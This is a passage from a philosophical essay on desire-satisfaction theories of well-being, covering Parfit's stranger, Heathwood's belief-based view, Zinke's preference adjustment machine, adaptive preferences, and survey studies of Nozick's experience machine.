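The main case on the other side is Parfit's stranger, whom Parfit meets and wants to recover from an illness, and who does recover without Parfit ever hearing of it. Heathwood notes that Parfit may have lost the desire by then, which would be a reason to ignore it. But we can suppose that Parfit goes on hoping for years. If actual satisfaction is what counts, his life still improves on the day the stranger recovers. In a more extreme case from Kagan, someone who loves prime numbers hopes that the number of atoms in the universe is prime. On the same view, he is better off if it is.

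This becomes a practical problem when we add up satisfaction across people. Suppose a hospital has a single dose of a drug and two equally sick patients. One is a recluse, and the other has chatted to a thousand kind strangers. Each stranger has a desire of strength 1 that she recover, and none will ever find out whether she does. If we count actual satisfaction, her recovery is worth 1,000 more than his, so the hospital should give her the drug. Her popularity would also count in her favour if the strangers were going to hear the news, but in that case her recovery would at least make them happier.

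Some preference utilitarians may accept this. Tomasik allows for preferences about things that nobody will observe, such as a deep ecologist's wish that nature be left untouched where there are no people. He is drawn to the preference view because he ultimately wants his own preferences to be satisfied, and not always to be made happier, so he reasons that satisfying other people's preferences is the nicest way to treat them. This is a good reason to respect the ecologist's wish, but a weaker reason to think that her life goes better when an unvisited forest survives. A utilitarian who counts the forest's survival without claiming that it benefits her is no longer maximising well-being.

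### The experience requirement

The experience requirement, which hedonists also use to defend the machine, implies that two people whose experiences are exactly alike are equally well off. This explains why the stranger's recovery doesn't make Parfit better off, since his experiences are the same whether the stranger lives or dies. But it also implies that the two businessmen are equally well off, because their experiences are the same, and that Nagel's man would be no better off if his friends were loyal. As long as Ada never discovers the forgery, her experiences are the same as if her brother had written the letters, so anyone who accepts the requirement has to say that the forged letters are as good for her as real ones.

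Kagan, who invented the deceived businessman, also gave an argument for the requirement. In "The Limits of Well-Being" (1992) he suggests that something benefits a person only if it makes a difference to the person herself, and not just to things related to her. A betrayal that happens elsewhere and is never discovered makes no difference to the businessman's mind or body. Kagan found this principle extremely plausible but admitted that he had no argument for it. In "Me and My Life" (1994) he explored the idea that the businessman's *life* went badly although the businessman himself was not badly off. But if well-being is how good a life is for the person who lives it, it's hard to see what it could mean to say that his life went badly unless he was worse off.

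Another argument for the experience requirement is that it would explain why, as many people believe, nothing that happens after someone dies can make her life go better or worse for her. But so would the weaker principle that only what happens during a person's lifetime can be good or bad for her in itself. Nagel's man is alive when his friends betray him, so this principle allows that the betrayal could harm him.

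The requirement might also explain why stones and other unconscious things have no well-being. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit quotes Lin's version of the challenge: if a conscious being's welfare can rise without any change in how things feel to it, why can't the same happen to a being that feels nothing? A desire theorist can answer that a being that feels nothing also wants nothing, at least in the sense that matters to well-being. Someone who thinks unconscious things can have genuine desires would need another answer.

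None of these arguments is very strong, and we don't need any of them to explain the stranger's case. We can explain it with the weaker claim that something is good for a person only if she is aware of it. On this claim, Parfit gets nothing from the stranger's recovery because he hasn't heard about it, and Ada gets nothing from the forged letters because there is no safe brother for her to be aware of. The letters would benefit her only if seeming to be aware of something were enough.

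Even the weaker claim needs some care. James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, says he could be worse off if someone cheated him out of an inheritance he never expected, even though he might not know about it. This seems right, but the money would have changed his later life, including many things he would have noticed. A loss can therefore harm someone by changing what they experience, even if they never recognise it as a loss.

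### Counting only desires about one's own life

Parfit suggests handling the case of the stranger by excluding some desires, while still requiring that the rest actually be satisfied. On what he calls the Success Theory, only desires about one's own life count. This excludes his desire about the stranger's health. The businessman's marriage is part of his own life, so his wife's infidelity makes him worse off whether or not he hears of it.

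Parfit admits that it may be unclear what this excludes, and Ada's desire is an example. He imagines an exile who tried hard to be a good parent and will never learn what became of his children. If their lives go badly because of mistakes he made in bringing them up, this is bad for him on the Success Theory, because he wanted to be a successful parent and wasn't. By the same reasoning, the rescue benefits Ada if she wants to have looked after her brother properly, but it may not if she simply wants him to be safe.

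Mark Overvold proposed a sharper test in 1980. Roughly, a desire counts towards a person's self-interest only if she would have to exist at the time for it to be satisfied. Ada's brother could be safe even if Ada had died yesterday, so her desire for his safety fails the test, and neither the rescue nor the forgery benefits her through that desire. Overvold would have accepted this result, because he was trying to explain how self-sacrifice is possible. If satisfying every desire served a person's own interests, someone who gave up everything for the cause she cared about most would be doing what was best for herself. On Overvold's view, if Ada spends her savings on the rescue, she may really be making a sacrifice for her brother.

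But rewording the desire changes the result. If Ada wants to be the sister of a man who is safe, what she wants can't be the case unless she exists, so her desire passes the test. It would be odd if her well-being depended on which wording better described what she wanted.

*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* objects to any limit of this kind with the case of an author who lives under a repressive regime and wants above all for his manuscript to reach readers in his field. A friend smuggles it abroad and publishes it, and readers admire it, but the author never finds out. His desire is satisfied, and on any reasonable reading it is about his own life. The paper holds that anyone who thinks the stranger's recovery does nothing for Parfit should also think that the book's success does nothing for the author. Neither man knows that his desire is satisfied. If Parfit did hear that the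 stranger had recovered, he would plausibly be better off, even though his desire was never about himself.

Someone might well disagree about the author and think that his life went better than it would have if the border guards had burned the manuscript. If a betrayal can harm someone who never hears of it, as Nagel thinks, it seems that a success should also be able to benefit someone who never hears of it. It is therefore hard to combine Nagel's judgement about the betrayed man with the paper's judgement about the author.

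### Counting belief alone

Heathwood's objection to the limit is instead that many desires that aren't about our own lives also matter. He counts all of them, but only when the person believes they are satisfied, so Parfit gains nothing unless he comes to believe that the stranger has recovered.

Heathwood analyses pleasure as wanting something and believing that one has it, so he concludes that this theory is the same as the best form of hedonism. The belief doesn't have to be true. His example is Al Gore, who for a time took delight in winning an election he hadn't won. Hawkins (2016) points out in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* that many philosophers assume the experience machine refutes any theory that considers only mental states, though she thinks the implications are more complicated than people usually realise. If those philosophers are right, Heathwood's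 theory fails along with the more familiar versions of hedonism.

On Heathwood's view, it is good for a woman to believe, while she is alive, that her relatives will bury her the way she wants, but carrying out her wishes after she dies does nothing for her. He adds that her relatives might still have an obligation to carry them out, as long as it comes from something other than her well-being. But a utilitarian thinks all obligations come from someone's well-being. For a utilitarian who accepts Heathwood's view, the best thing to do may therefore be to promise a dying woman whatever she asks for and then choose the cheapest burial, provided nobody who minds finds out.

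In a footnote, Heathwood suggests that the benefit might also depend on how firmly a person holds the belief. The simplest version would multiply the strength of the desire by the person's confidence that it is satisfied. If Ada is 80% sure that the letters are genuine, she gets 8 instead of 10, so the forger could benefit her more by imitating her brother's signature more convincingly.

*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* raises two objections to counting only the belief that a desire is satisfied. The first is that such a theory isn't a desire-satisfaction theory, because it doesn't require any desire to be satisfied. Heathwood can accept this, since he thinks his theory is also hedonism. The second is that it makes honest effort irrational whenever self-deception is easier. A student who wants to understand quantum mechanics could spend five years studying it, or a weekend with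 a hypnotist who convinces her that she already understands it. If the conviction lasted and she wanted nothing else from her studies, the weekend would give her everything that counts on this view, in less time.

Anyone troubled by this can add a truth requirement. Heathwood describes a version of the view on which believing that a desire is satisfied is worth more if the belief is true, much as truth-adjusted hedonism discounts false pleasures. He doesn't think this is necessary, and he recognises that the view would then no longer be a mental state theory.

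### Requiring both truth and awareness

According to *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, a person benefits from a satisfied desire only while she is aware both that she has the desire and that what she wants is the case. Nobody can be aware of something false, so the belief produced by the forged letters doesn't qualify. Awareness is also a conscious kind of knowledge, so a lucky guess doesn't count.

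To motivate this, the paper compares two men. One has everything he wants but believes, on excellent though misleading evidence, that he has none of it, and he is miserable every day. The other has nothing he wants but believes he has it all. Theories that count actual satisfaction imply that the first man is perfectly well off, and Heathwood's theory implies the same about the second. If neither man seems well off, then neither having what you want nor believing you have it is enough for well-being. The paper adds that someone who thinks ignorance makes no difference to well-being should be happy to take a dollar to forget that all his desires are satisfied.

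A defender of actual satisfaction can instead explain these judgements by supposing that people usually want to know that they have what they want, as well as to have it. Suppose Ada's desire to know whether her brother is safe has a strength of 4. If someone rescues him secretly, her desire for his safety is satisfied but her desire to know is frustrated. Counting frustrations as negative, she gets 10 − 4 = 6. She is better off than before, but not as well off as she would be if she knew.

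The paper objects that this gives the wrong result for two people in different universes who each hope that the number of atoms in their own universe is prime and will never find out. If the number is prime in only one universe, the person there must be better off, however much they both want to know, and this seems absurd. But a defender of actual satisfaction has already accepted the same absurdity in the original prime-number case, so the objection adds little. The paper's other example is a dog that wants its owner to be home when she is already there, hiding in the bathroom. The dog has no concept of knowledge and so can't want to know anything, but it seems no better off until it finds her. This would be a good counterexample if we could be sure what the dog wants, but it may want her company, which it doesn't have yet.

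Nagel's man is also a problem for the awareness requirement. He isn't aware of having loyal friends, because he doesn't have any, so he gets no benefit from friendship. But Nagel says the betrayal is a misfortune, which is worse than the absence of a benefit. If frustrated desires count against someone only when he is aware that they are frustrated, the betrayed man does as well, as far as friendship goes, as a hermit who never wanted any friends. If they count against him even when he is unaware of this, we need to know why satisfied desires don't also count in his favour when he is unaware that they are satisfied.

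### Happiness that would survive the truth

L. W. Sumner's *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) requires more for well-being than the belief that a desire is satisfied, but less than awareness that it is. Sumner identifies well-being with happiness, meaning satisfaction with one's life, but only if the happiness is informed and autonomous. Happiness that results from indoctrination, for example, is not autonomous. Whether happiness is informed doesn't depend only on whether the person's beliefs are true. Sumner thinks that how much an illusion matters is partly up to the person who has it, so we need to know whether she would still endorse her life if she learned the truth.

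Sumner considers a woman who has spent months or years relying on the devotion of a faithless partner. When she finds out, she may decide her happiness was worthless because it rested on a lie. But she may instead be untroubled and glad of the good times, and he doesn't think a philosopher should overrule her.

Ada would almost certainly be horrified to learn that someone had forged her brother's letters, so the happiness they gave her wouldn't count. A more easygoing sister might say that she could have done nothing for him anyway and was grateful for a peaceful year. Her happiness would count, so forging letters for her would make her better off. Sumner's theory therefore discounts happiness based on a pleasant illusion only if the person would object to the illusion. The theory is also hard to apply, because Ada will be distraught about her brother when she hears the truth, and we would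 need to separate that grief from her considered judgement of the year she spent believing he was well.

### Ada and her brother again

The table compares these views when somebody rescues Ada's brother and tells her, rescues him in secret, or forges letters while he is in danger. In the last column, somebody forges letters without knowing that he is already safe. As before, a frustrated desire scores zero, and the desire for his safety is the only one that counts. For Sumner's view, 10 stands for how happy she is when she believes he is safe.

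| View | Rescue and tell her | Rescue in secret | Forge letters, brother in danger | Forge letters, brother already safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual satisfaction, all desires | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Actual satisfaction, with Overvold's limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Believed satisfaction (Heathwood) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Satisfied and believed | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Satisfied, and she is aware of it | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
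| Informed and autonomous happiness (Sumner) | 10 | 0 | 0, unless she wouldn't mind | Probably 10 |

The last column separates true belief from awareness, which can matter a lot to a utilitarian with a budget. Suppose again that a hundred people believe that their brothers are in danger, that a rescue costs 100 and that a set of forged letters costs 1. This time thirty of the brothers are safe and have not written, but nobody knows which thirty. An investigator charges 5 to trace one brother and, if he is safe, bring back proof. The helper has 100 to spend.

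Suppose what counts is having a satisfied desire and believing that it is satisfied. She can rescue one brother who is in danger and tell his sister, which is worth 10. She can pay for twenty investigations, which should turn up about six safe brothers and be worth about 60. Or she can send forged letters to all hundred people, which is worth 300 because thirty of the letters will happen to be right about the brother's safety. Sending the forgeries therefore maximises utility, even though requiring the belief to be true was supposed to stop utilitarians from forging letters.

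If the person has to be aware that her desire is satisfied, the forgeries are worth nothing and the investigations are the best option. If only actual satisfaction counted, the investigations would be worth nothing, because the six brothers were safe all along. An investigator who finds a safe brother changes only what his sister believes. On the awareness view, this can be a better way of raising the well-being of the hundred than a rescue. The brother still in danger would gain far more from the rescue than any of the hundred, but this sum, like the earlier one, does not include his well-being.

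## Changing the desire to fit the world

A helper who maximises actual satisfaction won't pay for forged letters, because they do nothing for Ada's brother. But the drug that makes her care about the bridge outside her window instead does increase actual satisfaction, because it gives her a desire that really is satisfied. If a dose costs the same as a set of forged letters, a helper with 100 to spend can produce 1,000 units of actual satisfaction by drugging a hundred people in Ada's position, and only 10 by paying for a rescue. Requiring Ada to be aware that her desire is satisfied doesn't change this, because she is aware of it.

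Preference utilitarians usually have in mind keeping people's desires as they are and changing everything else to suit them, not using anything like the drug. Zinke calls this reading "world-directed". On its radical version, no other way of producing satisfaction has any value. Radical preference-directed utilitarianism is the opposite view, on which only satisfaction that comes from changing desires has value. Zinke rejects it quickly, because it seems good to satisfy a desire someone already has when this doesn't frustrate anyone else's. She defends liberal preference utilitarianism, on which only the total satisfaction counts, however we raise it.

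### The singer and the honeymoon

Zinke gives two cases in which changing someone's desires seems right. In one, your teenage daughter longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. You can't satisfy her desire, so Zinke thinks you should try to change it, perhaps by encouraging an interest in painting or sport, or by introducing her to punk. In the other, a couple are planning their honeymoon. He wants to go to the sea and she wants to go to the mountains, but they can afford only one trip and insist on going together. If each desire has a strength of 6, either destination is worth 6, but if you can persuade one of them to share the other's desire, the trip will be worth 12.

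Zinke thinks nastier desires often fit the second pattern. Someone who wants to torture a cat has a desire that conflicts with the cat's.

A world-directed utilitarian can explain these persuasive cases without giving any value to new desires. The daughter presumably also wants to be good at something and not to be laughed at, and painting may satisfy those desires. The couple want to enjoy the trip and want each other to enjoy it. To test whether changing a desire is good in itself, we need a case without these other desires. If parents hypnotised a girl into wanting to paint, and painting served none of her other desires, it would be much less clear that they had benefited her.

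Zinke's other argument doesn't depend on the cases. Most people find it plausible that satisfying desires is good. Anyone who also claims that it is better to satisfy the desires people already have than the ones we could give them instead needs to give a reason.

### Starting at the top

An obvious reason is that people don't want others to tamper with their desires. The daughter may want to be a star and also want nobody to talk her out of it. The second is a higher-order desire, a desire about her own desires. Zinke says she very strongly prefers that no neuroscientist change her preference not to commit suicide today. If such desires are common and strong, changing a lower-order desire will usually frustrate a higher-order one, and total utility may fall.

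She replies that we should change the higher-order desires first. Once we remove the daughter's wish not to be talked out of stardom, we can talk her out of it without frustrating that wish. If she has a third-order desire that protects the second-order one, we start there. If the hierarchy has no top level, we change all the relevant desires at the same time.

This reply assumes that a desire can't be frustrated once the person has stopped having it, which some desire theorists deny. Suppose Ada wants no one to ever make her stop caring about her brother. Somebody removes this desire on Monday, then makes her stop caring about him on Tuesday. She doesn't object on Tuesday, but until Monday she wanted this never to happen, and now it has.

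Zinke concedes that the method fails for one kind of desire. Someone might want nobody to interfere with any of her desires, including this one. Because this desire refers to itself, it has no place in the hierarchy, and nobody can remove it without frustrating it. But removing this one desire still raises total utility if the loss is 10 and the new desires add 1,000. The same answer applies to Ada's wish about her brother, even if that wish still counts after she has lost it.

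### The preference adjustment machine

This suggests a simple way to maximise satisfaction. Zinke's preference adjustment machine deletes all of a person's unsatisfied desires, then creates the strongest possible desires for everything that is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the person will badly want it to be even. Once everyone is on the machine, they all want the world to be exactly as it is.

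Most of the gain comes from creating desires rather than deleting them. Someone with three desires of strength 10, one satisfied and two frustrated, has 10 units of utility if frustrated desires count as zero, and −10 if they count as −10 each. Deleting the frustrated desires leaves her with 10 in both cases. Giving her a hundred new satisfied desires of strength 10 then raises her total to 1,010.

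Zinke finds the result no less counterintuitive if the machine can't create desires and can change only the content of those a person already has. A woman who wants her children to be well, her town to be safe and her novel to be finished could end up wanting three facts about fish to be true instead. Counting only informed desires doesn't do much to answer the objection either, since, as Heathwood notes, a fully informed person can still change what she wants for its own sake.

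Liberal preference utilitarianism implies that we ought to plug ourselves and everyone else into the machine. What happened afterwards would hardly matter. If the machine kept adjusting people as the facts changed, the survivors would be equally satisfied whether we cured malaria or let it spread. The political theorist Jon Elster raises a more general objection in *Sour Grapes*, a book about desires that shrink to fit what is available. According to the preface to its reissue, he argues that if preferences were infinitely adaptive, whatever we did would satisfy them, so we couldn't use utilitarianism to decide what to do.

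One argument for the machine is that it would abolish pain by making people want whatever they were feeling. This follows from the account of pain that Parfit considers, on which all pains are unwanted when we experience them and a sensation that nobody minded wouldn't be painful. Someone who thinks abolishing pain justifies any sacrifice can accept the machine, and Zinke tells such readers that the rest of her paper won't interest them.

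### Satisfying existing desires first

Zinke finds it counterintuitive that we should all plug in to the adjustment machine, but she wants to keep her conclusions about the singer and the honeymoon. She thinks preference utilitarians need a further rule to tell the cases apart, and offers her Preference Principle as an illustration. Under this principle, we should first satisfy the desires people actually have, and change them only if satisfying them is impossible, for instance because they are wildly unrealistic or contradict each other. The principle covers only desires that are for things wanted for their own sake and that would survive careful, informed thought. It therefore implies that we should help the singer to want something else, but not use the adjustment machine.

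Zinke's principle implies that we should satisfy desires when that is possible and use therapy to change them when it isn't. The second part is hard to accept as a general rule. Suppose Ada's brother is dead. Her desire that he be safe can no longer be satisfied, so the principle implies that someone should give her the drug. Many people would think it better for her to grieve. Zinke also imagines a starving man and says that we should give him food rather than make him want to die. But if there is no food, her principle seems to favour making him want to die.

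The meaning of "impossible" is also unclear when money is short. The helper with 100 to spend can rescue any one of the hundred brothers, but only one. If the other ninety-nine sisters' desires count as impossible to satisfy, then after paying for the rescue she should look for money to drug those sisters.

Zinke herself worries about how to justify the principle. If the only good is satisfied desire, there is no reason to satisfy existing desires first. One could appeal to people's autonomy, their identity, or their role in forming their own desires, but she sees no natural place for these in a theory that values only satisfaction. She fears that most other versions of the principle have the same problem.

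There may be a justification that doesn't mention autonomy. St. Jules, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, favours "preference-affecting" views, which value satisfying desires but are neutral about creating satisfied ones. On such a view, Ada's new desire about the bridge gives nobody a reason to administer the drug. This also explains why creating desires for facts about fish is pointless. Whether the view counts as preference utilitarianism is partly a question of definition, but it gives up the claim that only the total matters. In population ethics, it implies that there is no value in creating people whose desires will be satisfied, at least for those people's sake.

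### An addictive drug

Parfit had described a less drastic case in 1984. He imagines telling someone who judges a life by adding up its satisfied desires that he is about to improve hers by injecting her with an addictive drug. She will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it will become very painful if she doesn't satisfy it within an hour. He promises her enough of the drug that she can always satisfy it at once. The injections aren't pleasant or painful either, and she spends the rest of each day as she does now.

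She doesn't want to become an addict and will always mildly regret it, because the only inconvenience is having to carry the drug around. Say that her unmet wish to be free of it counts as −3 each day and that satisfying the morning desire counts as 8. She gains 5 units a day, or 1,825 a year. Adding up satisfied desires therefore implies that Parfit has made her much better off.

This is harder to accept than the singer's change of heart, because the daughter who takes up painting may come to be glad that she did, while the addict is never glad of the addiction. Zinke's machine would remove the addict's regret. In Parfit's example the regret remains, but the desires that the injections satisfy outweigh it.

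One could reply that she wants the injection only to avoid the pain of going without it. Her morning desires would then be like wanting snow only for the skiing, and wouldn't count. This may be true of many real addicts. But Parfit can stipulate that his addict wants the injection for its own sake, which leaves the total unchanged.

Parfit considers ignoring desires that a person would prefer not to have, which would exclude the addict's morning desire. But someone in agony strongly wants the sensation to stop, and would also prefer not to have that desire, since without it she wouldn't be in pain. Ignoring her desire would imply that being in great pain couldn't be bad for her, which is absurd. Parfit's own solution is to count only global desires, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it, but a machine that can change every desire can change those too.

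### Bare persons

In 1982 John Rawls objected that a theory in which only overall satisfaction counts assumes that people are prepared to take up any new convictions and aims, and to "abandon attachments and loyalties", whenever doing so promises more satisfaction. He called such people "bare persons".

To illustrate the objection, the philosopher Richard Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will replace all these attachments with a liking for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and will give him more satisfaction over his lifetime. St. Jules changes the new desire to a harmless one, for reading about science all day. This version is useful because Arneson would still be abandoning Sam, but a low opinion of television can no longer explain why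 the pill seems bad.

Rawls's complaint conflates what is good for Arneson with how he should approach his life, but a utilitarian can separate the two. A theory of what is good for him doesn't require him to keep looking for something better. If people who hold their attachments lightly have worse marriages, the theory gives him a reason not to hold his lightly. But if he is offered the pill and the gain is certain, the theory still implies that he'd be better off taking it. A utilitarian who had to choose for him, and could supply Sam and everyone else with similar pills, would have to give it to him even if he refused.

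St. Jules thinks it matters that Arneson will never have the new desires unless he takes the pill. We often overrule people because they're neglecting what they will want later, as when a child refuses the dentist. Arneson isn't neglecting any later desire if he turns the pill down, because he will never wish he had taken it.

Someone might instead say that the two lives are too different to compare. Arneson would then have no reason either to take the pill or to avoid it. If a friend swallowed it by accident, Arneson writes, we should be "neither glad nor sad" for the friend's sake. That seems wrong to anyone who would try to stop the friend from swallowing it. Treating the lives as incomparable would also make it hard to compare one person's desires with another's, which utilitarians need to do.

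### Wanting to plug in

The desire theory's defence against the experience machine is that most people want to live in the real world. This defence also looks less secure once desires can change. Lowe and Stenberg (2017) ask whether someone who accepts the desire theory should want to form a desire to plug in (*The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*).

Suppose a novelist has a desire of strength 10 to write a great book, and will probably fail. She could train herself to want only the experience of having written one, with the same strength, and to want to spend her life on the machine. The machine would then give her exactly what she wanted. Nobody would be tricking her, because she would really have the experience she wants. If her well-being is the total of her satisfied desires, she seems to have every reason to start the training.

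If she objects that she doesn't want to become someone who wants this, she is appealing to a higher-order desire, which she could also train herself out of. The defence that most people want reality relies on their present desires, and a theory that requires only maximising satisfaction gives them no reason to keep those desires.

A desire theorist could at least say that the experience machine is no longer special. If the novelist is willing to retrain her desires, she doesn't need to float in a tank. She would do just as well by learning to want the job she has and the weather she gets.

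### Fitting desires

Forrester (2024), in *The desire machine*, imagines nearly the same device as Zinke but asks only whether it is good for its user. Minor neurosurgery makes you want everything that happens. You go back to your ordinary life, enjoy all of it, lose any motivation to change anything, and sink into lethargy. Both hedonism and the desire theory seem to imply that you are better off, because you have pleasure as well as satisfied desires. Forrester thinks this is arguably worse than the experience machine, because we pity the user for the kind of person she has become rather than for the false circumstances she lives in.

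He argues his way to the machine in small steps. It seems sensible to replace a desire to go to Mars with a desire to do woodworking, because the second is easier to satisfy. But if easier desires are better, the best ones are those the world already satisfies. If we avoid this conclusion by judging every change by the desires a person had beforehand, we seem to condemn almost everyone for growing up, since a child who wants to be an astronaut has reason to want to keep that desire.

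Perhaps a change of desire is rational only if it makes a person's desires more coherent. She shouldn't want both *p* and not-*p*, for instance, or want something while wanting not to want it. A series of small repairs might improve her desires in this way, while the machine would replace them wholesale. Forrester has three objections:

- When we make our beliefs coherent, observation keeps supplying new information for them to fit. It's unclear what would do this for desires.
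- Coherence is both too demanding and too easy to achieve. An adult's desires aren't just a tidier version of the ones she had at five, yet there was nothing irrational about acquiring them. Meanwhile, someone with no desires at all is perfectly coherent, and Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his others.
- Even if coherence shows that you shouldn't enter the machine, it doesn't show that you would be worse off inside.

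The last of these seems the most important, because it applies to any rule about which changes of desire are rational. If the total of satisfied desires still measures well-being, such a rule merely forbids people from doing what is best for them.

Forrester therefore changes the measure. He thinks desires represent their objects as good, much as fear represents its object as dangerous, so a desire can fit its object well or badly. How much a satisfied desire adds to well-being depends on how fitting it is. If $f$ is the degree of fit, between 0 and 1, a simple version is

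$$W = \sum s \cdot t \cdot f$$

with $s$ for strength and $t$ for actual satisfaction, as before. If Ada's desire for her brother's safety has a fit of 0.9 and her new desire about the bridge has a fit of 0.1, the rescue is worth 9 and the drug is worth 1. Someone who leaves the desire machine wants every injustice in the world to happen, and these desires add little or nothing.

Forrester admits that this abandons pure subjectivism, because how well off a person is now depends partly on something other than what she wants. He thinks the departure is small, because what it is fitting to want can vary between individuals. For example, dog food is fitting for his dog to want but not for him.

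But the machine could be more selective. It could delete all of Ada's frustrated desires and make her care intensely about excellent things that are already true, such as that smallpox is gone and that most people alive today have someone who loves them. Her desires would then be strong, satisfied and fitting, and she would score very well while her brother was in danger. To avoid this, Forrester would have to count it as bad for her that she no longer wants her brother to be safe. That may well be right, but it means that something can be bad for her although none of her desires are frustrated, which is roughly what an objective list theorist thinks.

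### Sour grapes

Desires adapt to the world without any machine. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour grapes*, published in 1982 in the same collection as Rawls's complaint, Elster asks why the satisfaction of people's wants should be the test of a just society when a process that pre-empts the choice may have shaped those wants. If the fox doesn't want the grapes, a utilitarian who counts his desires seems to have no reason to let him have any.

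The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry about what adapting desires to circumstances means for people living in poverty or under oppression. Sen questions whether people's choices are a good guide to what they value when their surroundings have conditioned their values, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Amartya Sen as paternalist*, which criticises him. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum describes a woman who thought her husband's abuse was painful and bad but simply part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum thinks there is something wrong with a preference to put up with abuse, and that it shouldn't have the same role in social policy as a preference to protect oneself from it. People may also become content with very little, which is a widely voiced reason for rejecting happiness measures, according to LibreTexts' *The capability approach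 and adaptive preferences*.

Elster distinguishes the fox's adaptation, which happens without his noticing, from "character planning", in which someone deliberately gives up a desire she can't satisfy. He prefers character planning because the person remains in charge of it. A rule based on this distinction could replace Zinke's, but one of her own examples would violate it, because the singer's parents steer her towards painting so that she will forget about being a star, and she may never notice that they're doing it. Not everyone agrees that adaptation is a failure of autonomy. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, the philosopher Serene Khader also thinks that adaptive preferences count against utilitarianism, but she argues that they are not autonomy deficits.

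In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) thinks the critics have misdescribed the cases. She distinguishes preferring something from craving it. To prefer *x* to *y* is to be disposed to choose *x* over *y* after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. The fox has stopped craving the grapes, but he jumps for them as soon as they come within reach, so he preferred them all along. Similarly, Baber says that as a dieter she no longer craves crusty bread and smelly cheese, but would eat them if she could do so without gaining weight.

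This gives her a neat explanation of why improving someone's life is usually better than adjusting her to it. The fox's ranking is:

1. grapes and no frustration
2. no grapes and no frustration
3. no grapes and frustration

Losing the craving moves him from third place to second. Only the grapes would move him to first.

Baber applies this to two women whom Nussbaum interviewed in India. Jayamma hauled bricks at a kiln for starvation wages and didn't waste energy getting upset about it. Baber thinks Jayamma would gladly have taken a better job and reasonably believed that there wasn't one. Vasanti stayed with an abusive husband for years because she expected to be homeless without him. When her family unexpectedly took her back, she left. Neither woman preferred her situation to something better, so a preference utilitarian can say that both were badly off and that others should have given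 them better options.

Baber's reading of Vasanti is convincing, because Vasanti left once she had somewhere to go. The surveys Baber cites are more ambiguous. In them, the share of Nigerian women who thought a husband could be justified in beating his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. Baber suggests that many of the women had been reporting the local code of conduct rather than their own preferences, and later learned that people elsewhere live by different codes. She may be right, but we would see the same fall if some of the women had accepted the code and then changed their minds.

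Baber accepts that preferences sometimes really change. In 1973 a bank robber in Stockholm held several employees hostage, and one of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the prime minister by telephone to let her leave with her captors. The hostages, unlike the fox, weren't eager to escape when they had the chance. Baber says such changes are rare, and she is probably right, but her account gives no special weight to the preferences the hostages had before the robbery. She holds that autonomy and rationality matter only as means to satisfying preferences.

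Suppose the owner of Jayamma's kiln can either pay her properly or spend much less on a course that makes her content. If the course only stops her yearning, Baber can explain why the wages are better, since Jayamma would still take a better job if offered one. But the owner could buy a more thorough course, after which Jayamma would turn down the better job even with full information and plenty of time to think. A preference utilitarian who goes by her preferences after that course can't say the job would make her better off.

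## What people choose between illusion and reality

The desire theory's defence against the experience machine relies on most people wanting to live in the real world. The argument against hedonism relies on readers agreeing that plugging in wouldn't be best for someone. Researchers can check both assumptions by asking people, but for decades philosophers mostly consulted their own reactions and those of their students. Since 2010, several philosophers have run surveys. Two economists have also designed an experiment in which participants decide whether a person they never meet gets something real or a fake plus extra money.

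### Reasons for refusing

In 2014, Dan Weijers gave marketing and philosophy students the 1974 version of Nozick's scenario, in which people spend two years at a time in the tank. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 84% refused to plug in. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) tried a shorter version of the scenario, and 71% refused.

Weijers judged that 34% of the students who refused had ignored part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. He thought another 10% had added something to the story, such as the machine being scary or unnatural. And 9% said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing", which is a hedonistic reason to refuse.

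This weakens the 84% figure only slightly. Out of a hundred students, 84 refuse and 16 accept. Suppose we exclude every refusal in these three groups, and assume that the groups don't overlap so that we exclude as many as possible. About 39 refusals remain, so 71% of the remaining students still refuse. Even that figure seems too low. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for not plugging in, so it seems unfair to treat "unnatural" as a misreading.

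The calculation depends on people knowing and reporting their real reasons. A student who writes that she values reality may mostly be frightened of the tank, and one who writes that the machine could break may also care about reality but have mentioned only the first reason that came to mind. So we can conclude from the written reasons that disbelief in the story probably isn't the main reason people refused, but not what the main reason is.

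Some of Weijers's students also cited their responsibilities to others. Nozick tried to exclude this reason by letting everyone plug in, but people still gave it. This reason is compatible with hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a hedonistic utilitarian might refuse, because by staying out she could persuade two other people to plug in, which would produce more pleasure than plugging in herself.

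### Waking up on the machine

In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already on. People who refuse Nozick's offer because they value reality should want to leave, while those who refuse mainly because they dislike upheaval should want to stay. Psychologists call an irrational preference for the way things already are "status quo bias".

In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that a man comes to their door and says they are connected to an experience machine by mistake. A computer program has produced all their experiences so far. They can return to their real life, or they can stay connected and he will erase their memory of the conversation. De Brigard varied what the man says about their real life.

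| What the man says about the real life | Chose reality | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| They are in a maximum security prison | 13% | 87% |
| It is not at all like the life they have known | 41% | 59% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| Nothing | 54% | 46% |

People usually quote the 13% figure, the only one the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives. It comes from the prison version, which is weak evidence of how much people value either reality or the status quo, since nearly anyone would rather not be in prison. Nozick had set aside comparisons between the machine and a life of torture for much the same reason.

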